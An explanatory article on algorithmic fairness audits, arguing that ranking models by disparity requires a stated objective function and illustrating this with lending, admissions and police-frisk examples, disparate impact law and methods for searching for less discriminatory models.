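# Why fairness audits of algorithms need explicit objective functions

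## What does a fairness audit compare, and what is an objective function?

A fairness audit checks how a decision system treats different groups of people, often by comparing the system with alternatives. Such systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or a public contract. New York City requires a fairness audit for certain automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act provides for assessments of high-risk systems, as Tech Policy Press's *AI Audits Need a Power Test Not Just a Fairness Score* points out.

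The simplest audit compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. A more thorough audit checks whether another model would achieve the same goal with a smaller gap between the groups. The auditor must therefore know the goal precisely enough to tell which of two models achieves it better. An objective function is a rule that makes this comparison possible by giving each model or decision policy a number for how well it achieves the goal.

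### From an application to a decision

Suppose a lender offers one-year loans of 1,000 dollars. It receives 100 applications from people in Group A and 120 from people in Group B. The groups could be women and men, or two ethnic groups. Each application lists income, existing debts and missed payments. The lender uses a model fitted to its records of earlier borrowers. The model weights each entry, adds up the results and converts the total into a predicted chance that the applicant will repay within the year.

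Suppose one applicant has a value of 0.91. The lender multiplies this by 100 to get a score of 91. It approves everyone who scores 86 or more, so this applicant gets the loan and someone who scores 84 does not.

The model only makes a prediction. The cut-off is a separate choice, and moving it changes who gets a loan without changing the model. An audit therefore has to compare decision policies, each consisting of a model and its cut-off.

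To see where the cut-off of 86 comes from, suppose the lender earns 100 dollars on each loan that is repaid and loses 600 on each default. A loan to someone whose chance of repaying is p then brings in 100p − 600(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 600/700, or about 0.857. The cut-off follows from the lender's objective and the cost of its mistakes.

### Putting a number on the goal

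This lender's objective function is its profit in dollars, which is 100 times the number of loans repaid minus 600 times the number of defaults. At a cut-off of 86, the lender approves 78 people and expects 72 to repay and 6 to default, for a profit of 7,200 − 3,600 = 3,600 dollars. Lowering the cut-off to 80 would approve another 22 borrowers, of whom 18 would repay and 4 would default. Profit would fall to 3,000 dollars, so the lender stays at 86.

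Suppose a credit union has the same applicants and the same model, but wants to lend to as many people as possible who can repay. Its objective function might be the number of repaid loans. The cut-off of 86 yields 72 repaid loans and the cut-off of 80 yields 90, so the credit union prefers 80. This reverses the ranking of the two policies, even though no applicant's predicted chance of repaying has changed.

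In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan applies this mathematical idea to discrimination law. He writes that an objective function defines what an institution is optimising, which makes it possible to compare methods of achieving that goal. One of his examples is a law school that wants 90% of an admitted class to pass the bar exam. Anyone with the data can then check which admissions algorithm serves that aim better.

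### Goal, target outcome and training loss

People who build or audit models often fail to distinguish between the institution's goal, the outcome the model predicts and the quantity that training minimises. These are easy to confuse in the lending example because all three concern repayment.

The goal is what the institution is after, here profitable lending. The objective function expresses it in dollars.

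The target outcome is the recorded event that the model learns to predict, here repayment within the year. It is an imperfect proxy for the goal. A borrower who pays the last instalment two weeks late is recorded as a failure, although the lender has lost almost nothing. Someone who clears the whole debt in the second month is recorded as a success, even though the lender has collected little interest. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, stresses that accuracy is always relative to the output variable that someone chose. A model that is 95% accurate here correctly predicts whether 95% of borrowers repay within the year, not how much money they bring in.

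The training loss is a penalty for bad predictions, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the average penalty small. A common version is the log loss. If the model gave a past borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying and the borrower did repay, the penalty is −ln(0.9), about 0.11. If the borrower defaulted, the penalty is −ln(0.1), about 2.30, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

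That formula includes neither dollars nor the cut-off, so the loss can improve while the lender gains nothing. Suppose an old model gave some past borrowers who defaulted a 0.5 chance of repaying, and a new model gives them 0.3. The penalty for each drops from 0.69 to 0.36, but the lender would refuse them under either model because both predictions are far below the 0.86 cut-off. A low training loss shows that a model fits the records, but an auditor has to check separately whether the model serves the business. Engineers often call the training loss itself "the objective function", which makes the two easy to confuse.

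An audit can also go wrong by taking the target outcome for granted. Tech Policy Press warns that an audit that starts after the institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation.

### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in how a system treats them. Auditors usually measure it in selection rates, the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. The lender's 78 approvals break down as follows:

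- Group A: 30 approved out of 100, a rate of 30%.
- Group B: 48 approved out of 120, a rate of 40%.

The gap is ten percentage points. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, or 30/40 = 0.75, so people in Group A get loans at three-quarters of the rate of people in Group B.

To compute this ratio, the auditor needs only a list of decisions and each applicant's group. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) observe in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that it doesn't depend on whether anyone repaid. The auditor can therefore calculate it long before the loans fall due. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that algorithms may be preferable for pursuing equity, since disparities are easier to expose when an algorithm decides. An auditor can also run the same 220 applications through a second model and compare the results,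 which is hardly possible with a loan officer.

The best-known threshold for disparities in selection rates is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. In the EEOC's 2024 text, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will generally count as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule concerns hiring and promotion, but anyone can apply the same arithmetic to loans, and the lender's ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold.

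That result is only a first screen. Under the Guidelines, larger differences may not count when they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. If the lender's two groups really had the same chance of approval, a gap of ten points or more would still turn up by luck about one time in eight with this many applicants. With ten times as many applicants and the same approval rates, luck would not plausibly explain the gap. Conversely, smaller differences may count when they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. Approval rates of 36% and 40% give a ratio of 0.9, which passes, but a gap that size across 20,000 applicants split evenly between two groups is very unlikely to be due to luck.

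The ratio is also awkward because the same gap can pass or fail depending on how high the rates are. A ten-point gap fails the rule when the rates are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 0.75, but passes when they are 80% and 90%, a ratio of 0.89.

It is also easy to game. If the lender approved two more people from Group A at random, the group's rate would rise to 32% and the ratio to exactly 0.80, so the lender would pass without reassessing anyone's creditworthiness. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* raises this concern about developers who build such a test into the model as something to optimise. The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. Group A may have lower incomes, or the model may rely on information that has little to do with repayment. Finding out requires comparing the model with the purpose of the loans, and US discrimination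 law has a procedure for that.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. It comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991, and plaintiffs have also used it under the credit and housing statutes.

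A case runs in three steps:

1. **A disparity.** The person who sues shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. A rejected applicant would point to the lender's scoring model and the approval rates of 30% and 40%, preferably with more than 220 applications behind them.
2. **A business need.** The institution then has to justify the practice. An employer must show that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The lender would answer that its score predicts repayment.
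3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** The person who sues can still win by pointing to another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with less disparity, if the institution refuses to adopt it.

Suppose the rejected applicant's expert builds a challenger model and, on good evidence, projects these results:

| | Lender's model | Challenger model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in Group A | 30 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
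| Approved in Group B | 48 of 120 | 44 of 120 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Expected to repay | 72 of 78 | 72 of 78 |
| Expected profit | 3,600 dollars | 3,600 dollars |

The challenger is as profitable and narrows the gap. Without the profit row, the table would show only that 78 loans can be distributed more evenly, which a lottery could also do. A lender claiming a business need and an applicant proposing a less discriminatory alternative both have to state the model's goal, because "necessary" and "as good" are undefined without one.

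The legal standard for how close the alternative must come is less settled than the table suggests. The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes an available practice that has less disparate impact and "serves the employer's legitimate needs". The 1978 Guidelines refer to procedures that are "substantially equally valid". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), says the alternative must be equally effective. A challenger with an expected profit of 3,500 dollars would fail that last test but might well pass the others. The Office's opinion also sets a low bar for business need, requiring only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. All of these standards require someone to name the purpose.

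A lender that turns a woman down because she is a woman commits intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. This is illegal even if the lender's overall approval rates for women and men are identical, and she does not need to produce a better model. In a disparate impact case, by contrast, the central comparison is between practices. Fagan argues that motive is irrelevant to this comparison, which depends on whether a different tool would discriminate less. Kim and Eisler, however, report that the prevalent view values disparate impact theory for exposing discriminatory intent that would otherwise escape proof, and the Office of Legal Counsel would confine the theory to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of such intent.

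The two theories can also conflict. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the disparity alone did not give the city a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost a disparate impact case. According to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact theory, but courts still hear private claims and some states still apply it.

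### Proxies, model multiplicity and held-out data

A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected trait such as race or sex. A lender may leave race off its form but still ask for a postcode, which in a segregated city comes close to asking for race. Fagan imagines a bank that predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both facts lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only as signs of divorce. Income, by contrast, correlates with race but also directly affects the ability to repay, and lenders use it routinely. An auditor can therefore conclude little from finding a proxy until they have checked whether the model predicts repayment just as well without it.

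Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that perform about equally well but decide differently about individuals and groups. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 past borrowers, so both are 90% accurate. If they misjudge different people, they disagree about 200 borrowers, who may be spread unevenly across the groups. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally good and less discriminatory one almost always exists. Laufer and colleagues support a more guarded version. Each group's size and repayment rate limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity any model can reach, but within those limits they find that lower-disparity models exist in most reasonable settings, though showing that such models exist is different from finding one.

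Held-out data are cases that the developer keeps out of training to test the model on people it has not seen. Without them, a model can look perfect by memorising its training records. Laufer and colleagues give an absurd but valid example of a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and zero disparity on the new data, but it would ruin the lender. Even properly held-out data are incomplete, because the lender learns the outcome only for the people it approves. This is known as the selective labels problem. The lender will never see whether the other 142 applicants would have repaid, including any whom the challenger model would have approved.

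## Why can two models not be ranked for fairness without a stated goal?

The challenger model in the lending example beat the lender's own model because it narrowed the gap between the groups at the same expected profit. Many institutions have no figure like profit to hold constant. In a section of his article headed "Unmeasured Goals", Fagan argues that nobody can minimise discrimination by an institution that has not said what its decisions are meant to achieve.

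Fagan wants to minimise "proxy power", roughly how far a model relies on race or sex through other variables. The same logic applies to a gap in selection rates, which is easier to calculate.

### The argument in one line

Fagan argues in prose, but the idea fits into a line of mathematics:

Choose m to minimise D(m), subject to G(m) ≥ G(m₀).

Here m is any available model together with its cut-off, and m₀ is the one the institution uses now. D(m) is the disparity, for instance 1 minus the selection-rate ratio, which is zero when the rates are equal. G(m) is the model's score under the objective function. The formula selects the model with the smallest disparity among those that do the job at least as well as the current one.

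A critic who calls a disparity avoidable means that the institution could have achieved the same results with less disparity. The stated goal determines which models count as giving the same results. Without it, neither the critic nor the institution can show whether a proposed alternative is one of those models.

If an auditor drops the constraint and only minimises D, the goal is too easy to meet. A lender can reach zero disparity by approving everybody, and a university with limited places can reach it by drawing names at random.

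G only needs to rank models from worse to better, because the formula only compares G(m) with G(m₀). Units matter once someone wants to allow a small loss. Fagan imagines an employer whose model earns an extra 100 dollars a year per employee by using applicants' names, but produces a badly unbalanced workforce. Under the strict constraint, the employer may keep using the names. Many people would rather give up the 100 dollars, but Fagan points out that doing so replaces the goal with a different one, such as maximum profit less 1% of last year's sales. He suggests that courts might eventually settle on a standard of "practical equivalence".

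### A law school, two models and a lottery

In an invented example that uses Fagan's bar exam goal, a law school has 100 places and receives 700 applications from group 1 and 300 from group 2. It currently uses Model A, and a critic proposes Model B.

| | Model A | Model B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group 1 | 80 of 700 | 68 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Admitted from group 2 | 20 of 300 | 32 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
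| Selection-rate ratio | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Later pass the bar exam | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Average first-year grade | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Model A admits 11.4% of group 1 and 6.7% of group 2, a ratio of 0.58. Model B admits 9.7% and 10.7%, so the gap is much smaller and slightly favours group 2. The lottery admits 10% of each group on average.

If the school's goal is to have as many graduates as possible pass the bar exam, Models A and B do equally well, with 90 passes each, and the lottery produces 20 fewer. Model B is the fairer way to meet that goal, and the school cannot defend Model A's larger gap as necessary to get 90 passes.

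If the last two rows of the table are deleted, the lottery still has the best ratio, and no model could beat it, because a ratio cannot exceed 1. An auditor who ranks policies by the ratio alone would have to recommend lotteries to law schools, lenders and hospitals. A lottery is sometimes right. Many oversubscribed charter schools in the United States use one to fill their places, but they do so to give every applicant the same chance, which is itself a goal.

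Suppose instead that the school's goal is high first-year grades. Model B's class averages 3.2 against Model A's 3.4, so Model B is no longer an equal alternative. Both results can hold because the bar exam is pass or fail, so Model B's class may have just as many people who pass but fewer who excel. Changing the goal reverses the verdict on Model A, even though each model admits the same people as before.

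The wording of a goal can also change the answer. Suppose 94 of Model A's students would pass instead of 90. A school that wants as many passes as possible can then reject Model B, but one that wants 90% of its class to pass, as in Fagan's version, can't, because both models meet that target. An auditor therefore needs a more precise goal than "bar passage".

A school may also want both passes and high grades without saying how much each matters. If Model B's class had 92 passes to Model A's 90, but still had lower grades, nobody could say which model served the school better. The school could keep Model A and cite its grades, or switch to Model B and cite its passes. Fagan similarly argues that admissions committees gain discretion as their goals become vaguer. His main example is Harvard, whose stated aims included training future leaders.

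His example is about hiring. An employer needs 100 people and has a model that projects how much profit each candidate would add. When the model includes the candidates' undergraduate subject, which correlates with sex, it picks 60 men and 40 women. Without that variable, it picks 50 of each. The total projected profit is $20 million either way, so the employer can't easily claim that it needs the variable.

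### What Fagan says about missing goals

Even an employer that openly aims for profit seldom calculates what each new employee adds to it. Fagan gives three replies. The goal is already explicit in some fields, such as lending and public contracts that go largely to the lowest bidder. Elsewhere, new law could require institutions to state measurable goals. Without such a law, a plaintiff can guess at the employer's goal, perhaps profit or lower staff turnover, and propose a less discriminatory way to reach it. If the judge finds the guess reasonable, the employer would have to state its real goals and their relative importance.

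The last reply means that an institution cannot avoid comparison by leaving its goal unstated. But someone still has to guess the goal, and the comparison's reliability depends on that guess.

Fagan treats whether a goal is good as a moral question, separate from the technical work of comparing methods, and assumes that goals are lawful. This simplifies the comparison but leaves it open to abuse. The law school could choose first-year grades as its goal precisely because that goal favors Model A. Model A would then pass under the formula, and the audit would certify an unequal policy, as Tech Policy Press feared. An auditor therefore has to examine the choice of G as well as the models.

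### Building a model forces someone to choose an outcome

Economists have reached a similar view by studying how people build screening algorithms. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the screener, which gives each applicant a score, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from past records. Nobody can run the trainer without first naming an outcome for it to predict.

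A human manager can say that she hires "good workers" without defining the term, but someone who builds a model to rank police recruits has to decide whether a good officer is one who makes many arrests or one who gets on well with the community. If the builder picks arrests, the model will give high ranks to recruits who resemble past officers with many arrests, and the department will fill up with people like them. Good performance is hard to define even for a shop cashier, since it could mean a till that balances, punctuality, total sales or customers who come back.

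Questioning the manager may not help, because she can be sincere about her reasons and still be wrong about them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often don't know why they chose as they did and construct their reasons afterwards. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent about six seconds on each CV.

Once the outcome is on record, an auditor can retrain the model on other outcomes for which the firm has data and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. The auditor can also compare the firm's reason for choosing that outcome with its history. For example, a firm may say it trained its model on punctuality because it values punctuality most, but that explanation will look weak if years of performance reviews and promotions were based on something else.

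The auditor can also measure what would be given up to reduce a disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two hiring algorithms, one of which selects workers who are 1% more productive but cuts the number of minority hires by 10%. They don't claim that an algorithm can decide whether that gain justifies that loss, which is a value judgement, but with a human process nobody would know the two percentages.

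They warn that none of this happens automatically. Firms would have to keep their training data and records of how they built the model, and let others inspect both.

The argument also has a gap, because the target outcome the trainer needs may have little to do with the institution's goal. If a firm trains a model to predict whom its managers would have hired, the target outcome is "hired", and the firm has still not said what it hires people for. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn that such a model will reproduce whatever bias the managers had.

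Language models widen this gap. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that developers train these models very differently from conventional risk models, with no guarantee that their hiring recommendations track productivity. An employer can ask one for candidates with "leadership" or "fit" and get a ranking without anyone having decided what a good employee is.

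### Society's goal and the designer's goal

Even a clearly stated goal may leave open whose goal it is. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) uses two objective functions, one for society, represented by an imaginary "social planner", and one for the firm or official who makes the decisions.

The planner's and the firm's objective functions both multiply the outcome of each person admitted by a weight for that person's group, then add up the results. The planner may give a disadvantaged group extra weight, while a discriminating firm gives it less. If a firm gives women's output a weight of 0.8 and men's a weight of 1, a woman who would produce 100,000 dollars a year counts as 80,000. The firm will pass her over for a man who would produce 85,000, and it loses money by doing so.

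The firm and society may also care about different outcomes. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs instead of their health, which produced large racial disparities. The designers may have used cost as a convenient stand-in for health, or cost may have been the right target for hospitals and insurers that wanted to maximise profit but the wrong one for society. An audit against the private goal would show whether the disparity was necessary to meet that goal, but not whether the public should accept it.

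Rambachan and colleagues' best-known result is that a planner who wants more equal outcomes and controls the whole process should leave the predictions alone and change the admission rule. They write that most computer scientists who work on fairness instead add a constraint to the training procedure to make the predictions themselves "fair".

Suppose society gives a weight of 1.25 to a pass by a group 2 graduate and a weight of 1 to a pass by a group 1 graduate, and the law school ranks applicants by their weighted chance of passing. If the last applicant admitted from group 1 has a 0.80 chance, the cut-off for group 2 is 0.80/1.25, or 0.64. A group 2 applicant with a 0.70 chance gets in, but the weight doesn't change the model's estimate of that chance.

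A prediction only summarises the records. A planner who wants more passes from group 2 still needs to know which of its applicants are likely to pass, and removing variables makes that harder to predict. This holds even when the records are biased. If managers give women unfairly low performance reviews, the planner can correct for that when she converts predicted reviews into estimates of productivity. She should ignore the reviews only if she believes they carry no information about productivity.

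Kleinberg and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how much information can be at stake. They used a national survey that began in 1988 and took 4,274 White and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They then compared ways of admitting a class in which 14% of students would end up with a college grade average below 2.75:

- A model that ignored race admitted a class that was 7% Black.
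- A model that first adjusted the data, so that both groups had the same average high school results, raised this to 11%.
- A model that used race in its predictions raised it to 19%.

The model that ignored race did worst because high school results predicted college grades differently for Black and White students, so it rejected some Black applicants who would have done well and admitted others who did worse. The sample of Black students is small and the data are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about a university today. But the comparison has the same form as Fagan's argument, and it makes sense only because the researchers held the 14% constant.

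The result about admission rules depends on several assumptions:

- **Everyone agrees on the outcome.** Rambachan and colleagues call this assumption important and admit that it often fails. People disagree, for example, about whether a court that releases defendants before trial should care only about misconduct during release. The shorter paper adds that many screening decisions have no precisely defined outcome. The result therefore explains how to pursue an agreed goal, but it cannot supply one.
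- **The planner may set a different cut-off for each group.** In the United States this would risk a claim of disparate treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to be very uncomfortable with any explicit use of race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions. A planner who cannot vary the cut-offs has lost the tool on which the result relies, and may then have reason to change the predictions after all.
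- **The planner has a sound idea of how the records mislead.** If she misjudges how unfair the performance reviews are, her correction will be wrong too.

Rambachan and colleagues also consider a regulator who oversees private firms, some of which discriminate. If firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator should ban the direct use of group membership but allow every characteristic that predicts the outcome. In the model, discrimination then falls to zero. The result also assumes that the regulator and the firms care about the same outcome, that the regulator wants no more equality than a non-discriminating firm would produce, and that people with the same other characteristics have the same average outcome in every group.

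If firms disclose only the decision rule, the benefit disappears. The regulator can see that a firm uses some characteristic, but can't tell whether the firm uses it to predict productivity or to keep women out.

### Audits that need no goal

Auditors often find discrimination without knowing anyone's goal. New York City's audits of hiring tools calculate selection rates, which alone can support the first step of a disparate impact case. Model A's ratio is 0.58 regardless of the law school's goal.

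Auditors can also test whether race itself changes a decision. In an experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, researchers sent employers fictitious CVs that differed only in the name. CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. The test is easier with an algorithm, because the auditor can change one entry and run the model again.

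This second kind of audit provides strong evidence of disparate treatment, which a stated goal would seldom excuse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm that prefers White salespeople because its customers buy more from them. This preference is unlawful even though it does increase sales.

Neither kind of audit can show that a disparity produced by a neutral practice was avoidable. Suppose that neither Model A nor Model B uses an applicant's group or any input that changes when the auditor edits the group entry. Both pass the second test perfectly, although Model A has a ratio of 0.58 and Model B has a ratio of 0.91. The selection rates show this difference, but not whether Model B does the job as well as Model A.

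Researchers often compare people who are alike in every recorded respect except race. Jung and colleagues explain why this can hide the problem. In *Griggs*, the diploma requirement excluded Black workers. A statistician who compared only workers with the same schooling would have removed much of the disparity from the results, along with the effect of the requirement at issue. Whether schooling belongs in the comparison depends on whether the job requires it, and therefore on the goal.

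Jung and colleagues measured how statistical controls change the racial gap in frisk rates, using 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, a raw gap of 13 to 14 percentage points. When the researchers controlled for everything on the officers' forms, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

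They then accounted for the purpose of a frisk, which is to protect officers by finding weapons. They used about a million stops from 2008 and 2009 to build a model that estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon. They applied it to the later stops and compared frisk rates by race among people with the same estimated chance. The gap was now about 15 points. It was larger than the raw gap because the White people officers stopped were more likely to carry a weapon, yet officers frisked them less. Controlling for everything on the forms had hidden this, because the forms included entries such as "furtive movements" that correlate with race but barely predict weapons.

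The estimate has weaknesses. Officers see things they don't write down, and the police learn about weapons only when they frisk someone, which is the selective labels problem again. But when the researchers simulated a severe loss of information, the gap was still at least 7.5 points.

The same data suggest that much of the burden was avoidable. Only 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon, and officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. Jung and colleagues point out that by frisking only high-risk people, officers could recover almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of minority pedestrians. They can make that claim only because the number of weapons recovered can serve as G.

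Even with a clear goal, some questions about D remained open. Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but the order was reversed among high-risk pedestrians. Which group fared worse depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no disparate impact ruling that settles how to do this.

They chose frisks because the goal is clear and the outcome is well recorded. Their method needs such an outcome, and they note that it is often unclear how to define one in college admissions.

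## How is a model tested against a less discriminatory alternative?

Once an institution has stated its goal and chosen a recorded outcome to predict, an auditor can look for a model that serves that goal as well with less disparity. The auditor chooses the data, measures the current model's performance and disparity, searches for alternatives, and checks the best one on held-out data. Someone then has to decide how close two models' performance must be for them to count as equally good.

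Researchers who have built methods for this test mostly take the target outcome as given. Laufer and colleagues do so deliberately, but they note that a plaintiff in a real case could argue that the firm had chosen the wrong outcome to predict.

### Choosing the data and measuring the goal

In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) use 60% of a lender's records to train the lender's own model, 20% to search for an alternative, and the held-out 20% to test it. Real lending records include repayment outcomes only for people who got a loan, and no split can fix this selective labels problem.

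Accuracy, the obvious measure of success, treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a new model refuses ten fewer borrowers who would repay and approves ten more who default. It is as accurate as the old one, but it brings in 5,000 dollars less for the lender that earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 600 on a default.

Gillis and colleagues therefore track two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of applicants the model refuses among those who would repay. The false positive rate is the share it approves among those who would default. An alternative qualifies only if neither rate is higher than the current model's. In a simple lending business with loans of one size, the lender cannot earn less by switching to such a model.

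### Choosing a measure of disparity

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, but a lender can also treat groups unequally by making more mistakes about one of them. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, call these two concerns equal outcomes and equal validity. Validity is how accurately a model identifies people who would repay. It is often lower for racial minorities, partly because their credit reports contain less data.

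Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in Group A and 80 in Group B would repay. Group A's credit files contain so little information that the lender's old model predicts repayment no better than chance within that group. The lender then buys records of rent payments and fits a new model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in Group A | 70, of whom 28 default | 55, of whom 1 defaults |
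| Approved in Group B | 70, of whom 0 default | 72, of whom 0 default |
| Selection-rate ratio | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Good borrowers refused in Group A | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Good borrowers refused in Group B | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The old model selects both groups at the same rate, while the new model's selection rates fail the four-fifths rule. However, the old model refuses a much larger share of good borrowers in one group than in the other, and the new model refuses the same share in both. With the new model, 27 fewer people in Group A receive loans they could not repay.

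Caro and colleagues show the same tension in a simulation of a lender. They report that regulators and courts have looked almost entirely at equal outcomes, and they want regulators to weigh both measures. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The new model would count as more discriminatory by the gap in selection rates, which Laufer and colleagues use, but less discriminatory by the gap in false negative rates, which Gillis and colleagues use in their experiments.

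With more than two groups, the auditor also has to choose whether to measure the largest or the average gap between them. Gillis and colleagues warn that a dishonest lender could pick whichever measure makes it look as if no better model exists. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the measure before anyone sees results.

### Searching every linear model

With the measures fixed, the search becomes an optimisation problem. Gillis and colleagues write it like this:

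Choose f to minimise Δ(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂.

Here f is a candidate model and Δ(f) is its disparity. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's false negative and false positive rates. The two ε terms are the extra errors the auditor will tolerate, normally zero. The formula has the same form as the one built from Fagan's argument, but uses two measures of the goal instead of one.

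They search only linear classifiers, which approve anyone whose weighted total of features reaches a cut-off. Their program gives every past applicant a variable that is 1 if the model misclassifies that person and 0 otherwise. Adding up these variables within each group gives the exact number of mistakes for that group.

A standard solver then looks for the best weights using branch and bound. It divides the possible solutions into batches and calculates the lowest disparity that any solution in a batch could reach. If that is higher than the disparity of the best model found so far, it discards the whole batch, which lets it rule out huge numbers of models without trying each one.

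Most other methods replace the count of mistakes with a smoother formula that a computer can minimise quickly. Gillis and colleagues avoid this because a search that uses an approximation can miss a good alternative, and an auditor might then conclude that none exists. Their solver reports the lowest disparity it has found and a floor that no linear model can go below. When the two numbers are equal, the auditor knows the search is complete. A lender can use a high floor as evidence that it could not have done better, although a non-linear model or extra data might still help.

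They ran 18 audits across three public datasets, two kinds of baseline model (logistic regression, which is linear, and random forests, which combine many decision trees) and three scenarios, such as a lender tightening its credit policy. In every audit, they found a model that was less discriminatory on the data used for the search. In 14 of the audits, the solver proved within an hour that no linear model could do better.

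In 15 of the 18 audits, the gap was also smaller on the test data. In one audit of credit applicants, the gap in false negative rates between people with thin credit files and everyone else fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percentage points, while both error rates rose by about one point.

The limits on errors held up much less well. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the new model refused none of the good borrowers in the search data, which suggests that it had memorised them. It refused 20.9% of the good borrowers in the test data. Its false positive rate there was 62.3%, against 34.4% for the model it was meant to replace, which is too large a gap to count as equal performance.

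According to the published figures, only two of the 18 audits had no rise in either error rate on the test data. In those two, the gap narrowed by 0.4 and 1.1 points. Some of the increases in the other audits were tiny, but the results are much stronger evidence that disparity can fall than that it can fall without raising either error rate. Gillis and colleagues treat an alternative found this way as a reason for the lender to rebuild its model, and do not suggest adopting it as it stands.

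### Searching at random

Laufer and colleagues tried a simpler method. They retrained the same kind of model many times with small random changes, either randomly resampling the training records or changing the software's random seed. From up to 100 of these models, they picked the one with the lowest disparity on a separate evaluation set, then measured it on a test set they had not used to choose it. They repeated the search 2,000 times.

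One dataset, Adult, is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The table compares the chosen models with the average of all the models searched. Utility is a score that rises with correct approvals and falls with wrong ones.

| Model and type of search | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
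| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +0.012 |

The random forests improved slightly on both measures. Logistic regression reduced disparity but lost some utility. On the German credit data, none of the changes in disparity was statistically significant, probably because the dataset is small and the models had little disparity to begin with.

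The random forest chosen from new samples had the lowest disparity on the test data only 37% of the time. A firm that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing firms just because they considered and rejected such a model.

Other researchers propose a wider search. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) suggests varying the input variables, the way developers fill in missing data and the settings of the training procedure. Developers already try such changes to improve accuracy, so they could record disparity at the same time. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) recommends comparing different families of models before fine-tuning any of them, as a practical approach for organisations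 with few resources.

### Does accuracy force a disparity?

A firm may reply that no search could have helped, because it had to choose between accuracy and equality. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true.

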